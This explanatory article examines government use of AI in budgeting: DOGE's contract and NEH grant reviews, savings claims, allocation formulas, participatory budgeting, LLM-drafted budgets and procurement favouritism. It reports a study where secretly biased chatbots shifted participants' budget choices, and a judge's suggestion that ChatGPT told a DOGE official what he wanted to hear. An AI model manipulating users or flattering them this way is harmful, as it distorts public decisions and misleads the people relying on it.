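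If the agency makes the tool stricter, the tool might wrongly flag only 1 percent of useful contracts but catch only 60 percent of the wasteful ones. Precision would rise to about 76 percent, but the tool would miss 1,520 wasteful contracts instead of 380. Which version is better depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. For example, the agency might cancel every contract on the original list without checking, saving an average of $100,000 on each wasteful one. It would lose money overall if the average wrongful cancellation cost more than about $95,000 in termination fees, emergency replacements and disrupted work.

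A list that is half wrong can be quite useful if people check it. If a proper review takes two hours, reviewing all 76,000 contracts takes 152,000 hours, while reviewing only the flagged ones takes about 14,000. To finish in a month of 160 working hours, the VA would need 950 reviewers without the tool and 88 with it. Lavingia told ProPublica that 30 days was too short to review the VA's contracts by hand, which may be true of the full set. But the VA has nearly half a million employees and could probably find 88 who understood the flagged contracts.

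An agency needs to know the base rate to calculate the precision of a real review, and it can estimate that rate cheaply before it buys any software. It could have specialists examine 400 contracts chosen at random. If they found 20 wasteful ones, the rate would be 5 percent, give or take about two points. Running the tool on the same 400 contracts would then show roughly how often it makes each kind of mistake. There is no sign that the VA or DOGE did this, and they had little time to do it because the tool was finished on its author's second day.

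### The humanities grants

It is unclear how much the software influenced decisions in the VA case. A lawsuit over another DOGE review produced much better evidence, including the instruction given to the AI and sworn testimony from the man who wrote it.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, books, archives and exhibitions. Outside experts review applications, a council of private citizens makes recommendations, and the chair decides. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) describes how the government chose which grants to end.

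In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff rated grants made under President Joe Biden as having high, medium, low or no connection to these subjects. On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot" and put some of the results in a list called "Craziest Grants".

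Fox then turned to grants that NEH staff had found unrelated to the banned subjects. He pasted each description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a brief explanation in fewer than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications or the experts' reviews.

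The wording made false positives likely, because almost any history of people relates "at all" to a broad term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a plan to digitise a medical library's books with movable flaps, because that would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox's request for the verdict first didn't help either. An LLM produces its text in order, so the explanation came too late to affect the verdict.

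Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, didn't know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an outside email account.

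### What the court blamed

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful because they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

She did criticise ChatGPT for an "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of its explanations, and noted that it had only cursory descriptions to work from. She also suggested that it may have given Fox reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that he wanted them. This is reasonable speculation, but nobody tested it by asking ChatGPT the same question in neutral terms.

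The judge's findings depended on what the officials were trying to do. She accepted that some of ChatGPT's answers identified themes commonly associated with DEI, while others plainly didn't. In either case, she wrote, DOGE ended the grant because of the viewpoint it thought the grantee was expressing. The government may choose its own message, but she held that NEH grants support private expression, so the government couldn't withdraw them because it disliked the ideas. With a perfectly accurate classifier, DOGE would have pursued the same unlawful aim more thoroughly. On equal protection, the court found that the government had used explicit classifications such as race, sex and religion without a rational link to a legitimate interest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

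DOGE also lacked authority over NEH grants. Congress gave that power to the NEH chair, and the presidential orders that set up DOGE gave it only an advisory role. Its choices would have been invalid even if experienced historians had read every application without using AI. McDonald's name on the letters made no difference, because McMahon found that he hadn't made the decisions.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), Judge McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it didn't excuse the conduct. This part of the ruling could matter well beyond grants, since officials who delegate decisions to software will often be tempted to make the same argument.

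The ruling sets no standard for how good an AI review has to be. The plaintiffs also claimed that ending grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary, which would have tested the method more directly, but McMahon left that claim undecided because it was unclear which court could hear it. So the case neither forbids nor approves the use of an LLM by an agency head with proper authority to help find grants that break their terms.

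She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. A higher court may change the result, but the account of the method would be harder to dispute because most of it comes from the officials' own spreadsheets, emails and testimony. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to.

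### What the cuts saved

In October 2025 DOGE reported on its website that it had saved $214 billion through cancelled contracts and grants, staff cuts, asset sales and other measures. AI tools had a part in only some of these, so the total wouldn't measure what AI saved even if it were accurate.

Journalists who checked DOGE's claims found far smaller savings. Politico compared the claims with federal spending records in August 2025, when DOGE said it had saved $52.8 billion by cancelling contracts. Politico could match $32.7 billion of this to specific contracts, and found the savings on those were closer to $1.4 billion. In December the New York Times examined the 40 largest items on DOGE's list and found only 12 that appeared accurate.

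Much of the gap arises because DOGE measured savings against a contract's ceiling, the most it could ever cost, which agencies often don't reach. Suppose a contract has a ceiling of $10 million, and the agency has committed $3 million so far and would probably have spent $5 million by the end. Cancelling it saves about $2 million if the agency can't recover any of the committed money, but counting from the ceiling gives $7 million. Politico's figure is probably too low, because it counts money that agencies had committed and then took back, but not what they would have committed later. The true saving on those contracts is therefore likely to be above $1.4 billion, but there is no good reason to think it is close to $32.7 billion.

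Cancelling a contract also doesn't necessarily reduce total spending. Unless Congress takes the money back, the agency may spend it on something else, as the VA said it intended to do. That spending may be worthwhile, but it offsets the saving. Savings can disappear later too. If the humanities ruling stands, the government will owe money on grants it had counted as cancelled, and it will have paid for more than a year of litigation.

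A fair count of the savings would start with what the agency would have spent without the cancellation, then subtract termination fees, the cost of replacing the service, and the cost of reviewing the list and correcting mistakes. An AI system can help gather these figures, but it shouldn't be the only source of the contract values, as the VA's $34 million entries showed.

### Duplicate and improper payments

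The case for using software is stronger when the task is to find payments that break a definite rule. An improper payment is one the government shouldn't have made or made in the wrong amount, such as a second payment of the same invoice or a pension sent to someone who has died. Agencies also count as improper any payments they can't find enough documentation for, so the total doesn't measure fraud, or even money lost.

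GAO reported that US agencies estimated $162 billion in improper payments for the 2024 fiscal year, of which about $135 billion were overpayments. That is much more than DOGE claimed to have saved on contracts. Software could not prevent all of these payments, because many happen when an agency doesn't have reliable information about someone's income or circumstances.

To find duplicate invoices, a program compares their suppliers, amounts, dates and reference numbers. Exact matches are easy to find. Duplicates are harder to spot when someone has typed a zero as the letter O or entered the same supplier under two names, but a predictive model can score how likely two similar invoices are to be the same bill. A clerk then compares the two. Whether the government has already paid for the delivery is a question of fact, which the clerk can usually settle without deciding how much the delivery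 was worth.

Low base rates are a problem for this work too, but a smaller one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million invoices are duplicates, and a program catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It makes 950 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, a precision of about 49 percent, the same as for the contracts. But if each pair takes five minutes to compare, one clerk can check the whole list in about four weeks. A wrong flag also does less harm, because it delays an honest supplier's payment, whereas wrongly cancelling a maintenance contract can stop a laboratory's work.

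The best-known results come from the US Treasury, which said it prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year, up from about $650 million the year before. It attributed $1 billion of this to using machine learning to find cheque fraud faster. Most of the rest came from screening payments by risk. These are the Treasury's own figures, and they combine the money it recovered with its estimate of the losses it prevented, which is harder to verify.

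Simple data matching can find improper payments without AI. In a five-month trial, the Treasury compared payments with the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths and reported that this prevented or recovered $31 million. The committee of inspectors general that oversaw US pandemic spending checked applicants' Social Security numbers against official records. In 2023 it reported that people had used about 69,000 questionable numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in loans and grants. Some of those numbers may have been honest mistakes, and the money had already been paid out. The same check before payment would have cost little and given real applicants a chance to correct a mistyped digit.

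GAO supports using AI against fraud and improper payments, but it told Congress in April 2025 that good data and skilled staff were essential. If a death register lists living people as dead, even good matching software will stop their pensions, and someone has to be available to restore them.

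## Dividing a fixed budget among purposes

A spending review can free money, but someone still has to decide where it should go. A government can use a computer for this in at least three ways. It can publish a formula for the computer to apply, collect citizens' preferences and have a program choose the projects that fit them best, or ask an LLM to propose a budget. Each method needs weights for the competing purposes, but the weights come from different sources, and some are much easier to see than others.

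### A published formula

England divides most of its public health budget among regions by formula. NHS England, which runs the health service, pays regional bodies called integrated care boards, and these buy hospital, mental health and other care for the people in their area. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) explains the calculation. Ministers fix the national total first. Analysts then work out a target for each board:

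target = national total × (the board's weighted population ÷ England's weighted population)

The weighted population starts from the number of patients registered with family doctors. People count for more if they are likely to need more care or if they live where care costs more, so an area with many people over 85 gets a larger target than one with the same number of students.

Analysts estimate need from the care that similar people used in the past. People use more care where there are more clinics, so the statistical models include the local supply of care. The analysts then set supply to the national average for every area, so that a district doesn't lose money for having few clinics. Records of past care still miss people who were ill but weren't treated. To allow for them, and to reduce inequalities in health, the formula distributes part of the money according to deaths that prevention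 or timely treatment could have averted.

An independent committee of academics, doctors and managers advises on the formula. According to NHS England, the committee could not make an evidence-based recommendation on the size of this part, as in earlier years. The share stays at 10.2 percent for core services, 15 percent for family doctors and 5 percent for specialised care.

Changing these percentages can shift a lot of money. The core budget was about £126 billion in 2025/26, according to NHS England's allocation tables (2025). A hypothetical region might have 1 percent of England's population when weighted by estimated need and 1.3 percent when weighted by avoidable deaths. Raising the share of the core budget distributed by avoidable deaths from 10.2 to 15 percent would then add about £18 million a year to the region's target.

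NHS England moves boards towards their targets gradually, and the advisory committee has no say in the pace. A board more than 3 percent below its target gets an extra half a percentage point of growth each year, while one more than 3 percent above gets half a point less. Boards closer to their targets get smaller adjustments. A board that starts 5 percent below its target would still be about 3 percent below it after four years. Moving slowly protects services in overfunded areas, but patients in underfunded areas go longer without their full share of funding.

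The formula also does little to divide money among purposes. Its weights of 60 percent for general and acute hospital care, 14 percent for mental health and 4.1 percent for maternity are forecasts of each service's share of spending in 2028/29. The mental health weight directs more money to areas with many psychiatric patients, but the calculation doesn't test whether that weight should be 14 percent or 20. Ministers divide money between health and schools before the analysts start.

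Its great strength is that outsiders can check it, because NHS England publishes the workbooks and code, and the same data always give the same result. A board that thinks its target is too low can find the step responsible and challenge it.

### Counting residents' votes

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on projects and the government funds a set that fits the budget. The result depends on the rule for counting the votes as well as on the priorities residents express.

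A hypothetical town has $300,000, 100 residents and four possible projects that cost $100,000 each. Sixty residents want A1, A2 and A3, and the other 40 want B1. If the town funds the projects with the most votes, the three A projects each get 60 votes to B1's 40 and use up the budget.

*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes a different rule, the method of equal shares. It divides the budget on paper into an equal share for each voter, and groups of supporters then "buy" projects together. In the town, each resident gets $3,000. The 60 supporters of A1 pay about $1,667 each for it, and the 40 supporters of B1 pay $2,500 each. The first group then has $80,000 left and the second has $20,000, so neither can afford another project, although $100,000 remains in total.

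The town then needs a second rule for spending the remainder. According to *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the Polish city of Wieliczka raised every voter's share slightly in 2023 and reran the calculation, repeating this until the winning projects used up the budget or would have exceeded it. In the example, a share of about $3,334 lets the larger group buy A2 as well, which uses up the money.

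| Counting rule | Projects funded | Residents who get at least one project they want | Total approvals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes first | A1, A2, A3 | 60 | 180 |
| Equal shares, remainder kept | A1, B1 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal shares, remainder spent | A1, A2, B1 | 100 | 160 |

The residents want the same things in every row. These calculations can be done on paper, and a more powerful computer would get the same answers. The rule that the town adopts determines whether the supporters of B1 and A3 win or lose. An instruction to "give residents what they want" wouldn't settle which rule to use, because counting votes meets the most approvals while equal shares gives everyone something.

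The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023 to divide 50,000 Swiss francs. The method funded 17 of 33 projects, and every district received something, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). A "greedy" method, which starts with the best-supported projects, would have funded only 7, and those cost more on average. However, *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) applied equal shares to data from earlier votes elsewhere and found that it tends to drop some of the four most popular projects in favour of a larger number of less popular ones.

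*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that 1,703 people voted in Aarau and that Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have since used the method. Aarau has about 22,000 residents, so a fair rule still divided the money according to the wishes of roughly 8 percent of them. The sums were also small, and the projects were separate from one another. It is hard to see how groups of voters could "buy" a pension system, which pays people for decades under existing laws.

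AI can help design the counting rule. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had an LLM write rules as short programs, scored them on 617 real votes from North America and Europe, and had the LLM improve the best ones over many rounds. A rule lost points if its fairness score fell below a threshold the researchers chose. The fairness score measures the extent to which groups get the projects their share of the budget could pay for.

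In one test on larger votes, the LLM's rules achieved 81 percent of the highest possible benefit to voters, with a fairness score of 0.90. Equal shares, with the remainder spent, achieved about 80 percent and a score of 0.93. The LLM had found a slightly different compromise between benefit and fairness, and one that a city could read before adopting. One of the rules ranks each project by

√(share of voters who approve) ÷ (1 + the project's share of the budget)

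In the invented town every project costs the same, so this rule ranks them by votes alone and funds A1, A2 and A3. B1's supporters have a notional 40 percent share of the budget, which is more than enough to pay for B1, so this outcome would fail the researchers' own measure of fairness. A rule can score well on average and still leave two-fifths of a particular town with nothing.

### LLMs in the voters' place

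An LLM can also choose the projects itself. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave three freely available models the data from 24 small participatory budgets, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and $400,000 or $500,000 to spend. When the models could see the votes, about 80 percent of their answers had the right format and stayed within the budget. On average, the models achieved 67 percent as much benefit as a simple greedy algorithm.

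Some failures were basic. In one case, a model chose five projects costing $815,825 with a budget of $500,000. Its explanation corrected the overspending by cutting the list to three, but its final answer still contained all five. In another, the model stopped after spending $137,000, where the greedy algorithm spent $481,400. These were models from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a city that has the votes has little reason to use an LLM to count them, because a few lines of ordinary code do it exactly.

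Damle and Faltings then withheld the votes and showed the models only the projects and each voter's age, sex and education. The models achieved 68 percent of the greedy algorithm's benefit, about the same as with the votes. The researchers take this as a sign that LLMs could help where preferences are hard to collect. It may also mean that the models made poor use of the votes. A city that guessed what residents want from their age and sex would be relying on stereotypes, even if the guesses were right on average.

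Low turnout has led researchers to consider having an LLM vote for people who don't. *Generative AI voting* (2024) measures the distortion caused by abstention and compares it with two faults in an AI stand-in. The stand-in may choose differently from the person, or change its choice when the ballot format changes. The paper argues that fair voting rules are resilient to these faults. Researchers can check a stand-in's accuracy by giving people and models the same ballot, as *LLM Voting* (2024) did with 180 human and 180 simulated voters choosing among 24 projects in Zurich.

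In more recent work, agents argue on people's behalf instead of voting for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, 746 Americans took part in dividing an imaginary budget among AI safety priorities. As in public budgeting, more money for one priority meant less for another.

Each participant tried three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI model, which wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when the single model decided. They rated the first two processes about equally fair.

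Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure matches one of their questionnaires, but on the ten-point rating the agents closed only a little over half of it. The other people in every discussion were also simulated, so no participant faced a real neighbour who wanted the money for something else.

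The researchers also ran almost 6,000 discussions in which AI simulated everyone, to see whose wishes the final budget followed. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had the least. If residents brought their own agents to a city's budget talks, the budget might favor people who had better models or told their agents to cooperate less. The city could give everyone the same agent and limit the length of messages, but it would still have to decide how cooperative that agent should be.

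### Asking an LLM for a national budget

In the third method, nobody sets the weights in advance. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four commercial models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 from China and xAI's Grok-4. Each received the instruction "You are a public policy expert", the size of the budget and a short description of the country's problems. It divided the money among 12 areas with 72 subcategories and justified each share in a sentence or two. Each model did this six times for each country, which produced 48 budgets.

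The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of actual social spending, based on OECD and Eurostat data. Pensions and other spending on older people make up 40 to 45 percent of actual spending, but the models gave them an average of 15.3 percent in Spain and 14.1 percent in Germany. Housing actually gets about 2 percent, and the models gave it 8.7 and 8.2 percent, roughly four times as much. The researchers had predicted that the models would give housing too little.

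The models also disagreed with each other. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 percent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent, a difference of about $69 billion on a budget of $390 billion. The researchers could infer little about a model's priorities from where its company was based, since the most similar budgets came from Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same division for Spain as for Germany, while Claude adapted more, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

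Repeating the request could also change the answer. DeepSeek gave Spanish health care from 7 to 24 percent in six identical runs. Claude kept Spanish pensions between 24 and 26 percent, but its figure for German pensions varied from 15 to 26 percent. An English health board can trace its target to a line in a workbook, but a Spanish health minister who got 7 percent would have no similar calculation to check and could only ask again.

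### How far to trust the comparison

The study's reference figures don't quite match its categories. Its 12 areas include education, which OECD figures for social spending leave out. But the budgets in the prompts were about as large as actual social spending, at 26 percent of national income in Spain and 28 percent in Germany. The models therefore had to fund education from a sum that doesn't cover it in reality, which left less for the other 11 areas.

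For a fairer comparison, the table includes only the five areas for which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán give both figures. It uses the midpoints of their reference ranges and rescales each set of figures to total 100 percent.

| Area | Models' average | Reference | Models, rescaled | Reference, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 40–45% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% | 31% | 32% |
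| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% | 15% | 2% |
| Family and children | 5.9% | 8–10% | 10% | 10% |

Pensions still get only about half their reference share. But the shortfalls the study reports for health and families almost disappear, and the excess for housing grows to about six times the reference. These figures are rough, because a small change in the reference for housing changes the multiple a lot.

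Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. A simpler explanation is that the prompts listed housing as a problem in both countries and youth unemployment as one in Spain. But the prompts also listed ageing, so this doesn't explain the low figures for pensions. Running the models again without the lists of problems would help to separate the two explanations.

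The study also finds that programmes such as care for unaccompanied child migrants never got more than 1 percent of the budget, and treats this as a sign of bias. But the average share across the 72 subcategories is only 1.4 percent, so a low share for a narrow programme is weak evidence of bias.

The statistical tests have a more serious fault, because some reported values are higher than the tests can produce with this much data. The study has 24 budgets for each country. Its main test, Kruskal–Wallis, ranks them together to see whether the models differ. With 24 budgets its statistic can't exceed 23, but the paper reports values of up to 49.5. A second test compares two models at a time. With six runs per model its statistic can't exceed 36, but the paper reports 555 and 628.

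Such values are possible if the researchers counted every subcategory in every run as a separate observation. Pensions have five subcategories, which would give 30 observations per model and a maximum of 900. But the five figures in one run aren't independent, because when a model allocates little to older people, all five tend to be lower. The tests therefore probably overstate how certain the differences are. The averages don't depend on the tests. Smaller differences are much less certain, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions is almost certainly real, because even Claude's lowest run was about three times GPT-4o's average.

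In April 2026, the researchers tested models that were already old, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. Newer models may give steadier answers or have more information about each country's commitments, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

Even a flawless comparison with present spending wouldn't show that the models were wrong. Present spending reflects old promises and political bargains, and a reformer might reasonably want more money for housing. It is a better guide to what a government can do next year than to what it should do. Spanish and German workers have paid pension contributions for decades and expect pensions in return, so no finance minister could halve pensions in one budget. The prompts didn't specify which spending was already committed.

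Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose training models on real budgets or adding the actual figures to the prompt. Either would probably bring the answers closer to the reference. But a model that learned to match present spending would mostly reproduce the existing budget, and it would be no better at judging whether that budget is good.

### When the model only advises

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that LLMs should assist experts and never allocate money on their own. But a model that only advises can still change who gets the money. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, using an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans.

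The participants played a mayor who had to divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They first made their own allocation and sent it to GPT-3.5 Turbo for comment. After exchanging at least three messages with it, they made a final allocation. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to take a liberal view with one group and a conservative view with another. A third group got a neutral version.

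People moved towards the view of the model they talked to, even when that view went against their own party. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education and 3.4 to welfare. In a $100 million budget, changes of this size would move about $8 million.

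The biased model influenced participants who noticed its bias just as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but that knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, so some other trait may explain the difference.

Participants allocated imaginary money, and the researchers had deliberately biased the models. An experienced finance official who answers to a minister might be harder to sway, and a commercial model would usually be less biased. However, 48 percent of participants asked the model for its opinion on the allocation, and a busy official might do the same.

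The experiment also casts doubt on one obvious safeguard, having officials write down their own figures before they consult the model. The participants had done that and still changed their figures afterward. A ministry that kept both sets of figures could at least show legislators how much money officials moved between purposes after consulting the model.

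## Awarding contracts and posts without favouritism

Much of a public budget goes to contractors and public employees. How much favouritism an AI system could prevent in their selection depends on the stage at which it occurs.

### How favouritism gets into a tender

An official can help a friend at every step of an ordinary tender. The public body describes what it wants, estimates the cost, publishes a notice, collects sealed bids, scores them and signs a contract with the winner.

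An official can favour a company before any bid arrives by writing a specification that only that company meets. Telegrafi's *MIT-i pagoi 299 mijë euro për tenderin e pronave* describes a 2025 tender in Kosovo that may have been tailored in this way. The infrastructure ministry wanted a contractor to identify and register properties, and asked for three graduate surveyors, a drone for aerial mapping and software training from institutions in certain countries. After a competitor complained, the ministry reduced the requirement to one surveyor and dropped the restriction on training, but kept the drone. It then gave bidders a week to adapt, although the watchdog Demokraci Plus says they should have had at least ten days. The lowest bid was €167,750, and the ministry signed a contract for €299,740. The watchdog found irregularities, which could come from favouritism, haste or incompetence.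 The ministry may also have had a good reason to reject the cheaper bids.

Officials can also leak bids. Sealed bidding works because no company knows what the others have offered. If an official tells a friend that the best rival bid is €900,000, the friend can offer €899,000 and win. An AI system that scored the bids would correctly choose the friend's, and its log would contain no sign of the leak.

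Scoring is where a machine could help most, because part of the score is usually a matter of opinion. In an invented tender for school meals, price counts for 60 points and quality for 40. The cheapest bid gets all 60 points for price, and every other bid gets

60 × (lowest price ÷ its own price)

Company A bids €900,000 for a contract. Company B, which belongs to an official's brother-in-law, bids €1 million. A gets 60 points for price and B gets 54. If the panel gives A 30 points for quality, B needs 37 to win. Seven extra points for "a convincing approach" therefore outweigh a price difference of €100,000, and nobody can easily prove that B didn't deserve them. If a machine marked quality by published criteria, the panel would no longer decide those points.

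An AI system could also treat the same fault the same way for every bidder. In a second report from Kosovo, Telegrafi's *Raporti i D+: Procedurat e prokurimit prej 22.5 milionë eurosh*, Demokraci Plus found that public bodies had appointed evaluation committees irregularly and had given new reasons for excluding companies only after those companies complained. Software could record every reason when the decision is made.

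Favours continue after the contract is signed. A company can bid low because a friendly official will later approve expensive extras or accept thinner asphalt than the contract requires.

Managers can rig appointments in similar ways. They can write a job description around a nephew's CV, leak him the interview questions, or give him a temporary post and later make it permanent. The last method avoids a competition, so it also bypasses any machine that ranks applicants.

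| Favour | Would a machine that scores bids or applications stop it? |
|---|---|
| A specification or job description written for one candidate | No, it applies the criteria it receives |
| Leaked prices or interview questions | No, the friend's entry really does score best |
| Generous marks for quality | Largely, if officials can't change the marks |
| Excluding a rival over a small fault | Partly, if it applies the same rule to everyone |
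| Extra payments after the award | No |
| A post filled without a competition | No |

A broader system could compare specifications with those of similar tenders and check invoices against contracts. It would need far more data than the bids contain, and someone with the power to stop a suspect tender.

### What favouritism costs

The harm from favouritism is hard to measure because an official's friend may also have been the best candidate. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) gets around this by studying close local elections in Brazil. A party that narrowly wins is much like one that narrowly loses, so if the winner's supporters then get more public jobs, winning is the likely reason. Using records of public employees from 1997 to 2014, the paper finds that political connections had a large effect on who got jobs, both in offices and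 in front-line services, and led to the selection of less competent people.

Guo Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied governors in the British Empire between 1854 and 1966. Governors with social ties to the minister for the colonies were more likely to get better-paid posts. Because ministers changed, Xu could compare the same governor with and without a connection. While connected, governors granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These gaps in promotion and performance disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. An AI system that ranked candidates and ended favouritism in promotions might therefore also improve the work of officials already in post, because they could no longer rely on connections to advance.

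Favouritism in appointments can also lead to favouritism in contracts. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2019) examines South Korea after a presidential election. The new president appointed people from his networks to run state-owned companies, which then gave more contracts to private firms in the same networks. These firms did worse work at a higher cost. Schoenherr estimated the loss at roughly 0.15 to 0.21 percent of national income, which is a lot of money but a small part of a national budget.

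Most overpaying may have nothing to do with favours. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, examined what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods such as office supplies. They called waste active if the decision-maker gained from it, as with a bribe, and passive if nobody in the office gained. To separate the two, they studied what happened when a national purchasing agency, Consip, began offering deals that other public bodies could choose to use. An official who receives a bribe from his supplier has a reason to refuse a better deal, while one who overpays because he hasn't looked around does not.

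They estimated that 83 percent of the waste was passive. If every public body had paid as little as the thriftiest tenth, spending on these goods would have fallen by about 21 percent. On those figures, ending all corruption would have saved less than 4 percent of spending, and better buying would have made up the rest of the 21 percent. The proportions could be different for roads or software, where prices are harder to compare and bribes are easier to hide. The study measured only prices, so it didn't count unneeded purchases as waste if the price was fair.

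A program that only stopped officials' relatives from winning contracts would not have prevented most of Italy's overpaying, while a simple price comparison would have reduced both kinds of overpaying. A speech on the Albanian Government's website likewise attributes many faults in Albania's tenders to a lack of expertise rather than corruption, although a government has an interest in that explanation.

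### Taking choices away from officials

If officials use their discretion to help friends, limiting it should save money. Researchers have tested this in several countries that changed how much discretion officials have, and the results are mixed.

*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) examines a Hungarian reform that let public bodies avoid open competition for contracts below a certain value. Those that did so paid higher prices and chose less productive contractors. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite et al., 2021) examines public works in Italian towns. After a reform gave officials more choice, politically connected firms won a larger share of the contracts, and the winners were less productive. These effects were concentrated in the weaker public bodies.

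*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that giving officials more discretion over Italian public works contracts didn't worsen results and may have improved them, but made the same firms more likely to win repeatedly. A firm may keep winning because an official favours it or because it finishes work on time. Officials learn things about contractors that never appear in a bid, and an AI system that scored only the documents would not use this knowledge.

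Supervision can also raise the prices a government pays. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Officers given more freedom from the auditors who approved their spending paid 9 percent less with no loss of quality, and the effect was larger where the auditor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Software that checked purchases in minutes might keep the control without the delay, but if it added another approval to the existing ones, it would probably make buying more expensive.

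Some evidence supports using fixed tests to fill jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced tests for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test hired worse workers on average, so their private knowledge of the candidates didn't make up for their mistakes and biases. These were private employers, though, and the managers weren't necessarily helping friends.

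The Pendleton Act of 1883 required exams for some jobs in the larger US customs districts. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) found that the exams brought in better-qualified people and reduced turnover, but did not make customs collection more cost-effective. Districts also hired more people into posts that didn't require an exam. A government that lets an AI system fill its clerical posts should expect similar growth in posts the system doesn't fill, such as special advisers.

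### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made the most public promise to use AI to end favouritism in public contracts. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, calls it "a country of cousins", where everyone knows somebody. In September 2025 he gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use online government services since January. He said that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) recounts a pre-recorded speech in parliament in which Diella's avatar gave the simplest argument for impartial machines, that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to.

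It was never clear how much the government meant to delegate. According to Firstpost, Rama said that responsibility for awarding tenders would move step by step from the ministries to the AI, which would be a transfer of legal power. But El País quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions, which would leave the ministries in charge.

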